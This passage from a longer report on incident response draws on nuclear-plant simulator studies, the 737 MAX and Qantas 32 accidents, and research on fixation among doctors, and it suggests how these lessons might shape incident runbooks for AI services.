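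The written priorities do not settle every conflict. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes a simulated emergency in which a plant had lost its heat sink while a relief valve leaked water from the reactor's loop. Starting a safety system by hand would have countered the effects of the leak but could have delayed recovery of the heat sink. In one version, the only written guidance was a caution that operators could start the system if conditions "degraded", so the crew had to weigh the two risks itself.

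Thresholds can also prompt action late. By the time water or steam leaving the core reaches 1,200°F, most of the liquid water has already left the cooling loop. Engineers accepted this delay because the remedies are extreme. One is to restart the main pumps while the loop contains a lot of steam, which the pumps' designers did not intend. A lower threshold would give the crew more time, but the crew would also take such risks more often.

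The heat-sink tree has a less obvious delay. If all water to the steam generators stops while the level in one of them is still above 6 percent, the operator passes the level check and never reaches the flow check, so the tree does not give a red result until that level falls. The crew may notice the lost flow sooner, for instance at a step in the first procedure, but someone relying on the colours alone would not notice it until the result turned red.

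### The Boeing 737 MAX

Several procedures may also apply at once, and pilots may have only seconds to choose between them. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines this problem in light of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

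On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave a falsely high reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. An automatic function called MCAS then moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

The same false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. These alerts pointed to problems with speed and altitude, while the stabilizer was pushing the nose down. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the stabilizer's movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes disconnecting the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches.

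A different Lion Air crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and then turned it off again when the problem returned almost immediately. This was in effect a discriminating test, though a risky one. The crew went through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and flew the rest of the way by adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

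On the flight that crashed, the stabilizer moved nose-down automatically more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered them, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that it used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, and another automatic movement pushed the nose down.

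Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The tests therefore did not include a failed sensor, so the pilots did not experience the shaking column or the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take immediate action. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

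The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the US aviation regulator require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that might accompany such a failure. It also called for standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots see which action is most urgent. The investigators were examining how Boeing assessed the design, and they relied on preliminary accident reports. Their finding does not establish that better-ranked alerts would have prevented the crashes.

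Boeing's reason for leaving out the cause resembles the case for function-restoring steps, since in both the response should work whatever went wrong. But the cause that affected the stabilizer also produced the other alerts, which made the right response harder to pick out. An AI team that tests its runbook by setting off one alert at a time could make the same mistake.

### Qantas flight 32

On Qantas flight 32, the aircraft ranked the procedures for the crew. The Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board, and a few minutes later a turbine disc in its second engine burst. Debris tore through the left wing and the belly and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), reconstructs how the crew dealt with the messages that followed.

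The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, displays faults with the procedures for them. Red warnings require an immediate response, while amber cautions are less urgent. The highest-priority procedure appears first, and pilots are expected to finish it before starting the next. If a more important fault appears, its procedure replaces the one on the screen.

The first message reported an overheated turbine in the damaged engine. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and monitor it for 30 seconds. During that time, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message returned and the 30 seconds began again. The crew then shut the engine down. At one point, nearly all the warnings had cleared, but they returned 27 seconds later. The pilots' training manual allowed them to treat a message that disappeared as no longer applicable, which would have been misleading here.

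The pilots could still control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel. They decided to circle near the airport while they worked through the procedures, and kept reviewing that decision. They told air traffic controllers that they would need about 30 minutes, but according to the ATSB, the initial procedures took about 50. The ATSB's timeline shows the crew finishing the list of messages at 02:37:31, a little over 36 minutes after the first message. The 50-minute figure probably includes the review of the aircraft's systems that followed.

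The crew began to doubt the messages early on, because the damage was on the left but one message concerned the yellow hydraulic system, which the right-hand engines powered. About nine minutes after the first message, the pilots opened the engine display and then the hydraulics display to compare the information. They decided that ECAM was probably working and continued through its messages in the order shown. Airbus later told the investigators that every message corresponded to a real condition. The damaged wiring probably explains why faults appeared so far from the burst engine.

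Some fuel messages came back because resetting the fuel-measuring system recalled procedures the pilots had already completed. The crew spent a long time on the fuel messages, at one point keeping the fuel display open for eight minutes. They did not carry out every action mechanically. They were unsure whether the fuel system was intact, so they decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, the second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing, which gave the crew evidence from outside the monitoring system.

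ECAM ranked equipment faults, but the crew also had to judge whether the aircraft could perform the functions needed to land. The pilots tested how well they could control it, repeated the tests as they prepared to land, and calculated whether it could stop on the runway. They touched down about an hour and three-quarters after the first message and stopped about 150 metres from the runway's end.

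The crew could not shut down one engine after the landing because debris had damaged its control wiring, and it ran for about three more hours. ECAM normally delays some messages until five minutes after the last engine stops, so those messages did not appear while the engine was running.

One successful flight cannot show how much the ranking helped. Five pilots were in the cockpit, although the ATSB thought the usual crew would probably have responded in much the same way, perhaps more slowly. The flight shows that pilots can work through many faults in a fixed order while checking whether the order still makes sense. This crew had time to do so because the aircraft could keep flying, which the 737 MAX crews could not rely on.

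### Applying the design to AI services

An AI team can borrow the structure of the nuclear procedures but has to choose its own functions and priorities. For a shop's assistant that can issue refunds, the team might put preventing unauthorised payments first, protecting customers' data second, giving correct answers third and responding quickly fourth. If wrong answers and slow responses appeared together, the team would deal with the wrong answers first, even if the slow responses had set off more alerts. This example and the AI counterparts in the table are suggestions, and nuclear experience does not show how well they would work.

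| Part of the nuclear design | Counterpart in an AI runbook | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry conditions:** a reactor trip or safety injection | An alert, a rise in complaints, or an unauthorised action by a software agent | A fluent wrong answer may set off no alert, so the response may start late |
| **Two-column step:** an expected result and an alternative if it does not appear | A test with an expected result and a next step if it fails | Output is partly random, so one correct answer may not show that a repair worked |
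| **Transition:** an instruction to move to another procedure | A link from the model runbook to the one for the cache or document index | Teams change these parts often, so links and instructions can quickly become outdated |
| **Fold-out page:** conditions that apply throughout a procedure | A short list of events that require immediate action, such as an agent deleting customer records | Some harms take hours to appear, or need a person to recognise them |
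| **Critical safety functions:** six functions tied to physical barriers | Functions such as refusing unsafe requests, protecting private data and giving correct answers | No physical law determines the list, so its completeness is harder to check |
| **Status tree:** a few readings with fixed thresholds | Checks on refusals, sampled answers and agents' actions | Customers' questions change, and the model that grades the answers may itself be faulty |
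| **Order of priority:** colour first, then the order of the functions | Severity first, then an agreed order of functions | The right order depends on the service and on whom a failure would harm |
| **Function-restoring procedure:** restore water flow or remove heat another way | Restrict an agent's permissions, switch to an older model, or send questions to staff | A team can often switch an AI service off completely, but a reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown |

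## Simulator studies of nuclear crews facing multiple faults

Engineers designed function-restoring procedures so that operators could protect a reactor without knowing what was wrong with it. This raised the question for the NRC of whether operators still needed to understand an accident or could just read each step and carry it out. If following the steps was enough, plants could train operators mainly to do that; otherwise, operators would also need training and displays that helped them explain what they saw.

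Roth and colleagues watched crews deal with simulated emergencies that were hard to understand. They looked for signs of situation assessment, the explanation that responders build for what they observe. It is broader than diagnosis because it also covers normal conditions. For example, operators who know that the pressure is falling because they opened a valve have assessed the situation, although there is no fault to diagnose.

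### How the study worked

Two plants ran the emergencies on their training simulators during operators' regular retraining, with 11 crews from each plant. About half the crews were working shifts at the time, and the rest were administrative staff with operating licences. Each crew had four or five members. The supervising operator read the procedure and directed the others, two operators worked the controls, and a shift supervisor approved important actions. A technical advisor watched the status trees, though in some crews the shift supervisor also did this.

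Each plant ran one version of a lost heat sink scenario and one version of an interfacing system loss of coolant accident (ISLOCA), in which reactor water escapes through another system connected to the reactor's cooling loop.

| Scenario | Plant | Crews analysed | What went wrong | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Heat Sink 1 | 1 | 8 | The steam generators lost their water supply, then a relief valve leaked | The leak looked like an effect of the crew's own actions |
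| Loss of Heat Sink 2 | 2 | 10 | The same, but crews got the water supply back | Crews returned to a procedure whose steps would have cut it off again |
| ISLOCA 1 | 1 | 11 | Reactor water leaked into a low-pressure system, where a pipe later broke | The early symptoms looked like a leak inside the containment building |
| ISLOCA 2 | 2 | 9 | The same leak, but a heat exchanger broke and let the water into a third system | Most crews could not reach the relevant procedure by the written rules |

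This gives 38 cases. The researchers left out two crews in Loss of Heat Sink 1 that had accidentally set off safety injection, and two in ISLOCA 2 in which at least three members knew about the scenario beforehand.

The researchers filmed the crews and picked out what they said and did beyond the written steps, such as checking a gauge to test an idea. They counted anything a crew member did not mention during the exercise or the debriefing as unnoticed, so their figures for what crews noticed may be too low. The study can show where crews needed their own judgement and how they used it. It cannot measure how much that judgement improved the outcome, because it had no comparison group of crews told to follow every step literally.

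### A leak hidden by the crew's own actions

In the Loss of Heat Sink scenarios, the crew's procedure was to briefly open a relief valve on the pressurizer to lower the pressure in the reactor's loop. The simulated valve then leaked, although its indicator read closed. At Three Mile Island, a light had also misled the crew by suggesting that an open relief valve was shut.

Meanwhile, the crew was lowering the pressure in the steam generators to help get water flowing to them again. This cooled the reactor's water, which shrank, so the level and pressure in the pressurizer fell. A leak also lowers both, so the cooldown masked the leak. Three crews in Loss of Heat Sink 1 explicitly attributed the early fall to the cooldown.

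Later symptoms did not fit that explanation. The pressurizer level began to rise while the pressure kept falling, and a steam bubble formed in the reactor vessel. The tank that catches water and steam from the relief valve filled and in most cases burst. Together these symptoms point to steam escaping from the top of the pressurizer.

The crews' procedures had no step for looking for such a leak. All eight crews noticed the rising level and the trouble in the tank, but only five concluded that steam was escaping, three from the level and pressure together and two from the tank. Of the other three, Crew H attributed the rising level to a drain line that was out of service, which could explain the level but not the steam bubble.

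Roth and colleagues contrast two crews that saw the same symptoms. In Crew M, an operator reported that the pressurizer level was shooting up and that the reactor's water had reached its boiling point. The shift supervisor suggested a leak and reasoned that it had to be in the steam at the top of the pressurizer. The first operator doubted that the relief valve was leaking much. The supervising operator then proposed closing a backup valve on the same line to see what happened. The pressure in the tank stopped rising about five minutes after the first report. The crew stopped the leak before the pressurizer filled or the tank burst.

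Crew E also noticed the rising level, the boiling and the bubble. The tank burst within about three minutes. The supervising operator asked where the tank's water was coming from and later wondered aloud about a relief valve, but nobody suggested closing the backup valve. When water appeared on the containment floor, the crew considered whether a seal had broken. The water level in the reactor vessel fell from 97 to 80 percent. The supervising operator eventually acknowledged there was "something we can't account for", but judged that the core was still cool enough and that restoring the heat sink came first.

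### One cause for the remaining symptoms

The plant had two faults, a lost water supply to its steam generators and a leaking valve. According to Roth and colleagues, Crew M did better than Crew E because it looked for a single explanation of all the symptoms, while Crew E assumed several faults. Although this seems to support Occam's razor, a crew that insisted on one cause for everything would have kept trying to explain the rising level by the lost water supply or the cooldown.

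Crew M already knew about the first fault, the lost water supply, and looked for a single cause of the symptoms that neither this fault nor the crew's own actions could explain. This rule is narrower than preferring one cause in general, and it works only if responders know how the first fault and their own actions should affect the readings.

Crew M also had a good discriminating test available. Closing the backup valve was quick, had little effect on anything else, and would give a clear answer. The same test might have rescued Crew E, even though it assumed there were several faults, because its supervising operator had mentioned a relief valve. Five of the eight crews specifically suspected the relief valve, and four of them closed the backup valve. The fifth, Crew A, did not, because its supervising operator worried that the backup valve might not reopen if the crew needed it.

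The same two crews reversed roles in ISLOCA 1, which had a single underlying leak. Crew M decided that there were two separate leaks. Crew E also thought at first that there were two faults, but settled on one explanation for everything after learning by telephone which system was in trouble. Looking for a single cause was therefore not a fixed habit of the more successful crew.

Crew M may have thought there were two leaks because it didn't notice that a tank had burst. In ISLOCA 1, the leaking water reached the tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. This connected the radiation inside the building to the trouble outside it. Two crews, including Crew M, ended the exercise believing there were two leaks, and neither had mentioned the burst tank. Responders who miss the middle of a causal chain can easily mistake its two ends for separate faults. Telling them to look for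 one cause may not help until they find the link.

### A symptom that disappeared

ISLOCA 1 also shows how a fault can become harder to detect over time. The low-pressure system removes heat from the reactor after a shutdown. When high-pressure water leaked into it, an alarm signaled high pressure there, amid many other alarms, shortly before the reactor tripped. Later, a pipe in the low-pressure system broke and released the pressure, so the gauge that could have revealed the problem looked normal.

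Five of the 11 crews knew about the alarm when it came on, and four used it or the matching gauge to identify the problem early. Of the six that missed it, four did not identify the problem until an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building next door, telephoned with strong evidence of it. Crews J and L never received that evidence.

Crew J listed the ways water could enter the burst tank. It first suspected the seals on the reactor's main pumps. Before the crew isolated them, the supervising operator asked what harm this might do, and the crew agreed it would do none because the pumps were not running. The reactor's pressure continued to fall, so the crew looked for another explanation. About 40 minutes after the reactor tripped, the supervising operator asked which alarms had come in first. The technical advisor found the pressure alarm on the printed record, and the crew worked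 out that water could be flowing backwards through leaking valves. Crew L had the same clues but never traced the problem to the low-pressure system.

The printout helped because it preserved the order of events after the readings had changed. Restarting a service or switching models can clear a symptom while its cause remains, so an AI team may likewise need its alert history.

Having several people in the room also helped. Five crews began ISLOCA 1 with an implausible explanation. Three of them later found a better one, and each time it came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. Three crews are too few to give a reliable rate, but the finding supports asking someone else to check an explanation that is not working.

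By the end, eight of the 11 crews had an explanation that fitted all the symptoms. One knew only that something was wrong in the low-pressure system, and the other two thought there were two leaks. Even under the correct explanation, the leak could have entered the low-pressure system by either of two routes, and only two crews had workers check the less likely one. Skipping that check made no difference in this simulation, but in a real accident it could have let the leak continue.

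### Guidance that crews could not reach

A plant may have the right procedure but give operators no way to reach it. In ISLOCA 2, the procedure for an ordinary leak had a step that sent crews to the ISLOCA procedure if there was radiation in the auxiliary building. The researchers timed the scenario so that the radiation would usually appear after the crew had passed this step.

Only one of the nine crews met the written condition when it reached the step. Six reached the step before the radiation appeared, and two had already moved to another procedure. The rules gave the crews no grounds for going back when the radiation appeared later. Three crews decided to consult the ISLOCA procedure anyway.

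The researchers also suppressed the alarm that had helped some crews in ISLOCA 1. Five crews still realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the pressurizer was losing water quickly but pressure and humidity inside the containment building were not rising as expected. The other four noticed symptoms that an ordinary leak would not cause. All nine eventually found the problem in the low-pressure system.

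The second leak was harder to find. A broken heat exchanger was letting radioactive water from the low-pressure system into a third system, which supplies cooling water to other equipment. The emergency procedures did not cover this, but a procedure for less serious faults did. It included a diagnostic step in which crews switched part of the cooling-water system to a different set of pumps and pipes. The switch produced misleading evidence by setting off radiation alarms there too, and some crews wrongly concluded that the part they had moved was leaking. Crew 11 had suspected equipment in the low-pressure system but changed its mind after the switch.

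Five crews settled on the heat exchanger as the explanation, one of them because the instructor told them. At least seven tried to isolate it. Crew 3 did not, because its supervising operator took "out of service" to mean "isolated" and thought it was already cut off. Crew 3's shift supervisor noticed that the tank inside the containment building had burst but did not tell the others.

### A loop between two procedures

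Crews in ISLOCA 2 also needed to cool the reactor and lower its pressure, and a separate procedure covered this. Crew 9 could not get to it because two other procedures kept sending it back and forth:

1. The leak procedure asked whether the reactor's pressure was stable or increasing. It was increasing slightly, so the crew moved to the procedure for stopping safety injection.
2. That procedure told the crew to turn off all but one of the pumps that were adding water. With less water coming in, the pressure fell.
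3. Because the pressure was falling, the crew had to return to the start of the leak procedure, where it turned the pumps on again.
4. The pressure rose slightly, and the sequence began again.

Each instruction made sense for the reading at that moment. But the reading depended on whether the pumps were running, and the procedures told the crew to turn them on and off. The pumps could only just replace the leaking water, so the crew could have repeated this cycle indefinitely.

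The technical advisor noticed the problem on the second pass and suggested leaving the pump off when the crew went back to the leak procedure. The pressure would then be falling when the crew reached the question about it, so they could continue through the later steps to the cooldown procedure. An expert on the procedures later proposed instead turning the pumps on as instructed but ignoring the second instruction to change procedures. Both solutions required the crew to understand why the steps were there and depart from one of them.

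Crew 10 was supposed to move to the cooldown procedure only if the pressurizer level was falling, but the level was rising slightly. The supervising operator knew that the plant was still losing water and made what he called a "judgment call" to move on anyway.

### Dividing the work

In both ISLOCA scenarios, crews had to both look for the leak and work through the procedures. Some crews did these jobs in turn and often spent a long time on the step for finding the leak. In other crews, some members searched while the supervising operator and a colleague continued with the procedures.

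The six crews that split up reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten that alternated. Roth and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but the groups were small. The comparison also combines the two scenarios, and seven of the ten alternating crews were in ISLOCA 2. In ISLOCA 1 alone, the averages were 34 and 42 minutes. The researchers did not tell crews which method to use, so better crews may have been more likely to split up.

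Splitting up can cause a new problem if one group changes something the other needs. In Crew 7, the group looking for the leak had shut off a cooling-water loop, and the supervising operator later reached a step that required cooling water. The shift supervisor, who had followed both efforts closely, knew which part of the system was leaking and suggested restoring the other part.

### Steps that would have undone the recovery

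Crews in Loss of Heat Sink 2 restored the flow of water to the steam generators with a different set of pumps. The function-restoring procedure then sent them back to the procedure they had been using before the water supply failed. That earlier procedure was written for the usual pumps and included a step to close valves that the crews had just opened, which would have cut off the water again.

All eight crews that went through this procedure left the valves open. One supervising operator explained that the crew had opened the valves intentionally and would not close them again. The procedures' background documents already covered such conflicts, with a warning that operators should use judgement to avoid undoing a recovery.

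The instructions to start safety injection were harder to judge. Starting it could also have interrupted the restored water supply, but the reactor needed the extra water if the relief valve was still leaking. The cooldown alone could lower the pressurizer's level and pressure enough to meet some of the written conditions, so crews had to decide whether there was also a leak.

| Written instruction | Crews to which it applied | Crews that followed it | Would following it have been right? |
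|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valves on the water supply | 8 | 0 | No |
| Start safety injection if the pressurizer pressure is too low | 7 | 0 | Yes for the two crews with a leak, no for the other five |
| Start safety injection if the pressurizer level is below 4 percent | 5 | 1 | No, because none of the five had a leak |
| Start safety injection if the reactor's water is too close to boiling | 2 | 1 | Yes, because both had a leak |

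All seven crews in the second row decided that the low pressure came from the cooldown. Five were right, but Crews 5 and 11 had a leak that they had not found. Their explanation was plausible, and it matched what happened to most of the other crews.

Crew 11 later corrected its mistake by following a written rule. Its technical advisor noticed that the water was too close to boiling, a condition listed on the fold-out page, and the crew started safety injection. Crew 5 met the same condition but did not notice it before the exercise ended. Its supervising operator was effectively working alone, because the other members knew the scenario and gave him readings without interpreting them.

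Crew 2 made a similar mistake at first. It attributed the falling pressurizer level to the cooldown and started another pump to raise it. The extra pump made it harder to tell how much the cooldown was affecting the level. An alarm from the tank then made an operator suspect the relief valve and close the backup valve. The supervising operator realised that the leak might have caused part of the fall.

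Three of the ten crews closed the backup valve along with the relief valve, so their plant never had a leak. The other seven were exposed to the leak for long enough to look for it, and five of them found it.

### Literal wording and intended meaning

Some procedure steps can mislead a crew even when its explanation is correct. In both ISLOCA scenarios, one step required the crew to check whether steam generator pressure was stable or increasing. If it was falling, the crew had to return to the start of the procedure. This check was meant to detect a broken steam or water line, but cooling the reactor also lowers the pressure.

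Across the two scenarios, 12 crews saw the pressure falling when they reached the step. Nine attributed the fall to the cooldown, so they treated the pressure as stable and went on. Their training supported this interpretation. In Crew G, the supervising operator explained the choice to the shift supervisor, checked that there was no sign of a broken line, and asked both control operators whether they agreed. Crews needed to know the step's purpose, as well as its wording, to answer it correctly.

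Similar difficulties appear in a later research programme with real crews at the Halden laboratory in Norway. In *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011), different teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance using human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes. Independent experts then compared the predictions with what the crews did.

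This phase covered nine actions that crews might have to take after a tube ruptures in a steam generator, including cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. The scenario had a basic version and a complex one, in which a steam line also broke and masked the ruptured tube by removing its usual indications. The complex version also tested how crews responded to a relief valve whose indicator read closed in one variant and open in another. The next phase of the programme examined four actions after a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators.

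Bye and colleagues list problems that crews in the Halden study had with procedures, including judging whether a reading is rising or falling, conflicts between a step's literal meaning and its intention, using the fold-out page, and notes and cautions. Roth's crews had trouble with all four. The list also includes following steps verbatim, so keeping closely to the wording can cause difficulty, even though it is also a safeguard. However, the study was meant to test methods of prediction, and it did not assign some crews to follow procedures strictly and others to use more judgement.

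### How often crews failed

Roth and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of crews had difficulty identifying the source of the problem and responding to it, and they name one such crew in each scenario. The estimate seems too low by their own results, because three of the eight crews in Loss of Heat Sink 1 never identified the leak. They classify only Crew H as performing poorly in that scenario, although Crew E did not find the leak either.

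The result also depends on what is measured. A crew could protect the core without finding every fault, and none of the failures led to serious core damage in the simulation. Stopping the immediate harm and finding its cause are separate achievements for a responder, and a single failure rate can hide the difference.

The 38 cases cannot be used to estimate how often crews fail in real accidents. The researchers chose scenarios that would challenge the crews and arranged the timing so that important guidance was missing or hard to reach. Ordinary emergencies should usually be easier. But the participants were licensed operators in a training simulator who expected an emergency, and a tired crew that did not expect one might do worse.

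The figures also do not transfer directly to AI services. An on-call engineer may have much less practice in emergencies than a nuclear operator, and may start out alone. The kinds of mistakes crews make do carry over, such as blaming an earlier repair for a new fault's symptoms.

### When to depart from a procedure

There is a good case for strict adherence. Roth and colleagues accept that if the crews had followed the procedures by rote, they would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe core damage. The writers of emergency procedures aim to protect the core, not to give the best response to every accident. Strict adherence also limits the harm from a confident mistake like the one Crews 5 and 11 made.

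The disadvantage is delay. In the ISLOCA scenarios, the reactor would have lost a large amount of water before the procedures led crews to deal with the leak. In Loss of Heat Sink 1, the water level in the reactor vessel would have had to fall below 40 percent first. A plant may survive the delay, but it has less margin if another fault occurs.

Some crews in Loss of Heat Sink 1 interpreted the procedure more strictly than it required. An earlier step had told them to block the automatic start of safety injection, and a caution said they might need to start it by hand if conditions degraded. Only four of the eight crews read this caution aloud. In the debriefing, six crews said they could not have acted on the worsening readings until the readings met a specific written criterion. They had taken "degrade" to mean meeting that criterion, although the caution left the decision to them.

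At the other plant, nine of ten crews read the caution aloud, and some took a pressurizer level below 17 percent as enough reason to consider safety injection. The two plants had different procedures and training, so the study cannot show why their crews interpreted the caution differently. But a procedure that gives responders discretion needs to make that clear, and vague wording may not do so.

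Better-written procedures can close some gaps. The first plant's version had no link to the ISLOCA procedure, but the developers later added one. Crew 4 found a clear mistake in another step, which sent operators to the procedure for a ruptured tube when there was no radiation from the steam generators. The supervising operator got approval to ignore that instruction, and the plant later corrected the wording.

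Other gaps depend on when symptoms appear. Procedure writers could address one by putting the check for radiation in the auxiliary building on a fold-out page, so that crews would keep looking for it. This would have helped in ISLOCA 2, but every extra condition on that page gives crews more to remember, and Crew 5 overlooked one that was already there. Roth and colleagues doubt that writers can anticipate every order of events, and they argue that operators need to understand what each procedure is trying to achieve. They acknowledge that their simulations alone do not settle this, and they also rely on real accidents and experience in other fields.

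Understanding the plant also helped crews follow the procedures correctly. In three of 20 runs of the Loss of Heat Sink scenarios, the crew missed an instruction to change procedures. Each crew noticed two steps later, when it had to confirm an automatic action that it knew had not occurred, and went back and found the instruction. A crew that simply carried out each step might have continued with the wrong procedure.

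The crews in ISLOCA 1 show how responders can depart from a procedure with some care. Ten of the 11 considered closing a valve to cut off the affected part of the low-pressure system. This might stop the leak, but it would also disable emergency cooling equipment during what looked like a loss of coolant. Six crews decided to close the valve straight away. The other four waited, mostly because they had no written instruction to close it, but eventually chose to do so.

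The crews discussed whether the plant needed the equipment now or might need it soon, whether they could reopen the valve, whether something else could do the same job, and whether another procedure supported the action. The supervising operator usually consulted the rest of the crew and got approval from the shift supervisor.

Crew 7 took a similar approach in Loss of Heat Sink 2, when the pressurizer level met the written condition for safety injection. The supervising operator worried about breaking "the letter of the law". The technical advisor argued that the cooldown had caused the low level and that the crew should check the other readings. They agreed to wait, but the supervising operator told the control operator to report if the level could not be maintained. If that happened, they would start safety injection. About three minutes later, the level had risen to 6 percent.

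## Why responders keep their first explanation

The simulator crews that mistook the effects of a leak for those of their own cooldown had a good reason at first, because a cooldown also lowers the readings they were watching. *Behind Human Error*, a book on how people run complex and hazardous systems, treats this as typical. A first explanation tends to fit the partial evidence available early in an incident, and the error is keeping it as the evidence changes.

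### How an explanation survives contrary evidence

The book describes a heart operation in which doctors set up a device to drip sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, into the patient. The device sounded an alarm because it detected no flow. Someone found a closed valve on the line, opened it and restarted the device, but the same alarm soon sounded again.

The doctors did not know that the way the device was assembled let the drug run freely. The closed valve had held the drug back, but once the valve was open, the drug poured through in a continuous stream. The device measured flow by detecting separate drops, so it again reported no flow.

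The patient's blood pressure was falling, so a doctor pressed the button marked "off". This cut the power to the device but did not stop the drug. The upper blood pressure reading fell below 60, about half its usual value. The team began to search for a cause but ruled out the device because they saw that it was off.

The doctors believed that no drug was reaching the patient, so they took the second alarm to mean the same as the first. When they pressed the button, the display went dark, which seemed to confirm their explanation. An engineer who suspects that a software agent is deleting files could make a similar mistake after disabling it on a dashboard. If disabling it only prevents new tasks from starting, a task already under way will keep deleting files, and the engineer may look for another cause because they believe the agent is off.

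This was also a compound failure, in which the closed valve masked the faulty assembly. Opening the valve was the right repair for the fault the doctors had found, but it exposed the patient to the fault they had not found. They still protected the patient by giving drugs that raised the blood pressure, and these happened to be ideal for countering nitroprusside. They noticed the nearly empty bag only when they went to hang another one beside it. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

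### The forms fixation takes

*Behind Human Error* counts an error as fixation only if it persists even though the people involved had evidence that could have changed their minds, or a way to get it. This requirement separates fixation from simple ignorance. The nitroprusside case is borderline because a metal shield hid the shrinking bag and a sensor blocked the view of the drip.

The book summarises work from 1990 in which De Keyser and Woods distinguished three forms. The examples from AI services are invented.

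| Form | What responders do | Example in an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| "This and nothing else" | Stay with one explanation or strategy and repeat the same checks or actions | A team blames the model and rolls it back to one older version after another |
| "Everything but that" | Move between many explanations but never consider the right one | A team suspects the model, the prompt and the cache, but never the program that grades the answers |
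| "Everything is OK" | Explain away signs that something is wrong | A team dismisses complaints because the error rate is normal |

Responders showing the second form may look flexible because they keep changing their minds. Anaesthetists use almost the same three labels, according to *On Reducing Fixation Errors* from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF).

Fixation is more likely on "garden-path" problems, where early evidence points strongly to a plausible but wrong answer, and the evidence for the right one comes later and is usually weaker. The book attributes mistakes on these problems to applying a generally sound method to the wrong kind of case. For example, an alert two minutes after a model release is strong early evidence that the release caused the problem. If the real cause is an outdated document index, the evidence for it may be a few complaints about one product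 that come in slowly.

Haute Autorité de Santé (2023), the French health authority, warns that practitioners do not notice their own fixation, although others may see it as stubbornness. It adds that stress, alarms, noise and pressure for results make fixation worse. Engineers work under some of the same conditions. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026), a practitioner's note on incident response, lists time pressure, problems that change quickly, and systems that nobody understands as a whole.

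But a responder who keeps an explanation is not necessarily fixated. Some contrary evidence is a false alarm, and someone who reconsiders everything at each new signal may never form a coherent picture. People who already know the answer can also easily claim that a particular clue should have changed the team's mind. *Behind Human Error* said that researchers had hardly studied how people balance revising an explanation against keeping it coherent. A later study of anaesthetists shows what can happen when they revise too readily or too little.

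### A simulated breathing emergency

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, developed a theory of how people diagnose a problem while trying to fix it. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), an earlier version of the work, describes the emergency that the theory draws on. Rudolph had watched 39 advanced anaesthesia residents, doctors training in the specialty, handle it in a fully equipped simulated operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient.

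Each resident took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube, letting through too little air to keep her alive. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could also have explained the problem, but some of the evidence contradicted each of these. Treatment for any cause other than the blockage brought no lasting improvement.

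Rudolph recorded the diagnoses, treatments and tests that the doctors mentioned as they worked, and later reviewed the video with them. She identified four patterns. The last three columns give averages.

| Pattern | Doctors | Solved the breathing problem | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
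| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Only seven of the 39 doctors, or 18 percent, solved the problem. Morrison and colleagues also report that nine diagnosed it correctly, so two doctors apparently found the cause without fixing it.

The fixated doctors considered other diagnoses, nearly four on average, but kept returning to their favourite. They either repeated the same treatment step or failed to move on to the next one. In vagabonding, the most common pattern, doctors jumped from one plausible diagnosis to another without doing enough to confirm or rule out any of them. None of these 17 doctors solved the problem, although they considered more diagnoses than the adaptive doctors did.

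The adaptive doctors differed most from the others in how many different steps they took for a diagnosis. This doesn't prove that taking more steps led to success, because more knowledgeable doctors may have both tested more thoroughly and recognised the blockage more readily. Rudolph also based the categories on the doctors' behaviour, so some of the differences between the groups are built in. All the doctors faced the same emergency, so the proportion in each group could be quite different in another one.

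### Acting in order to learn

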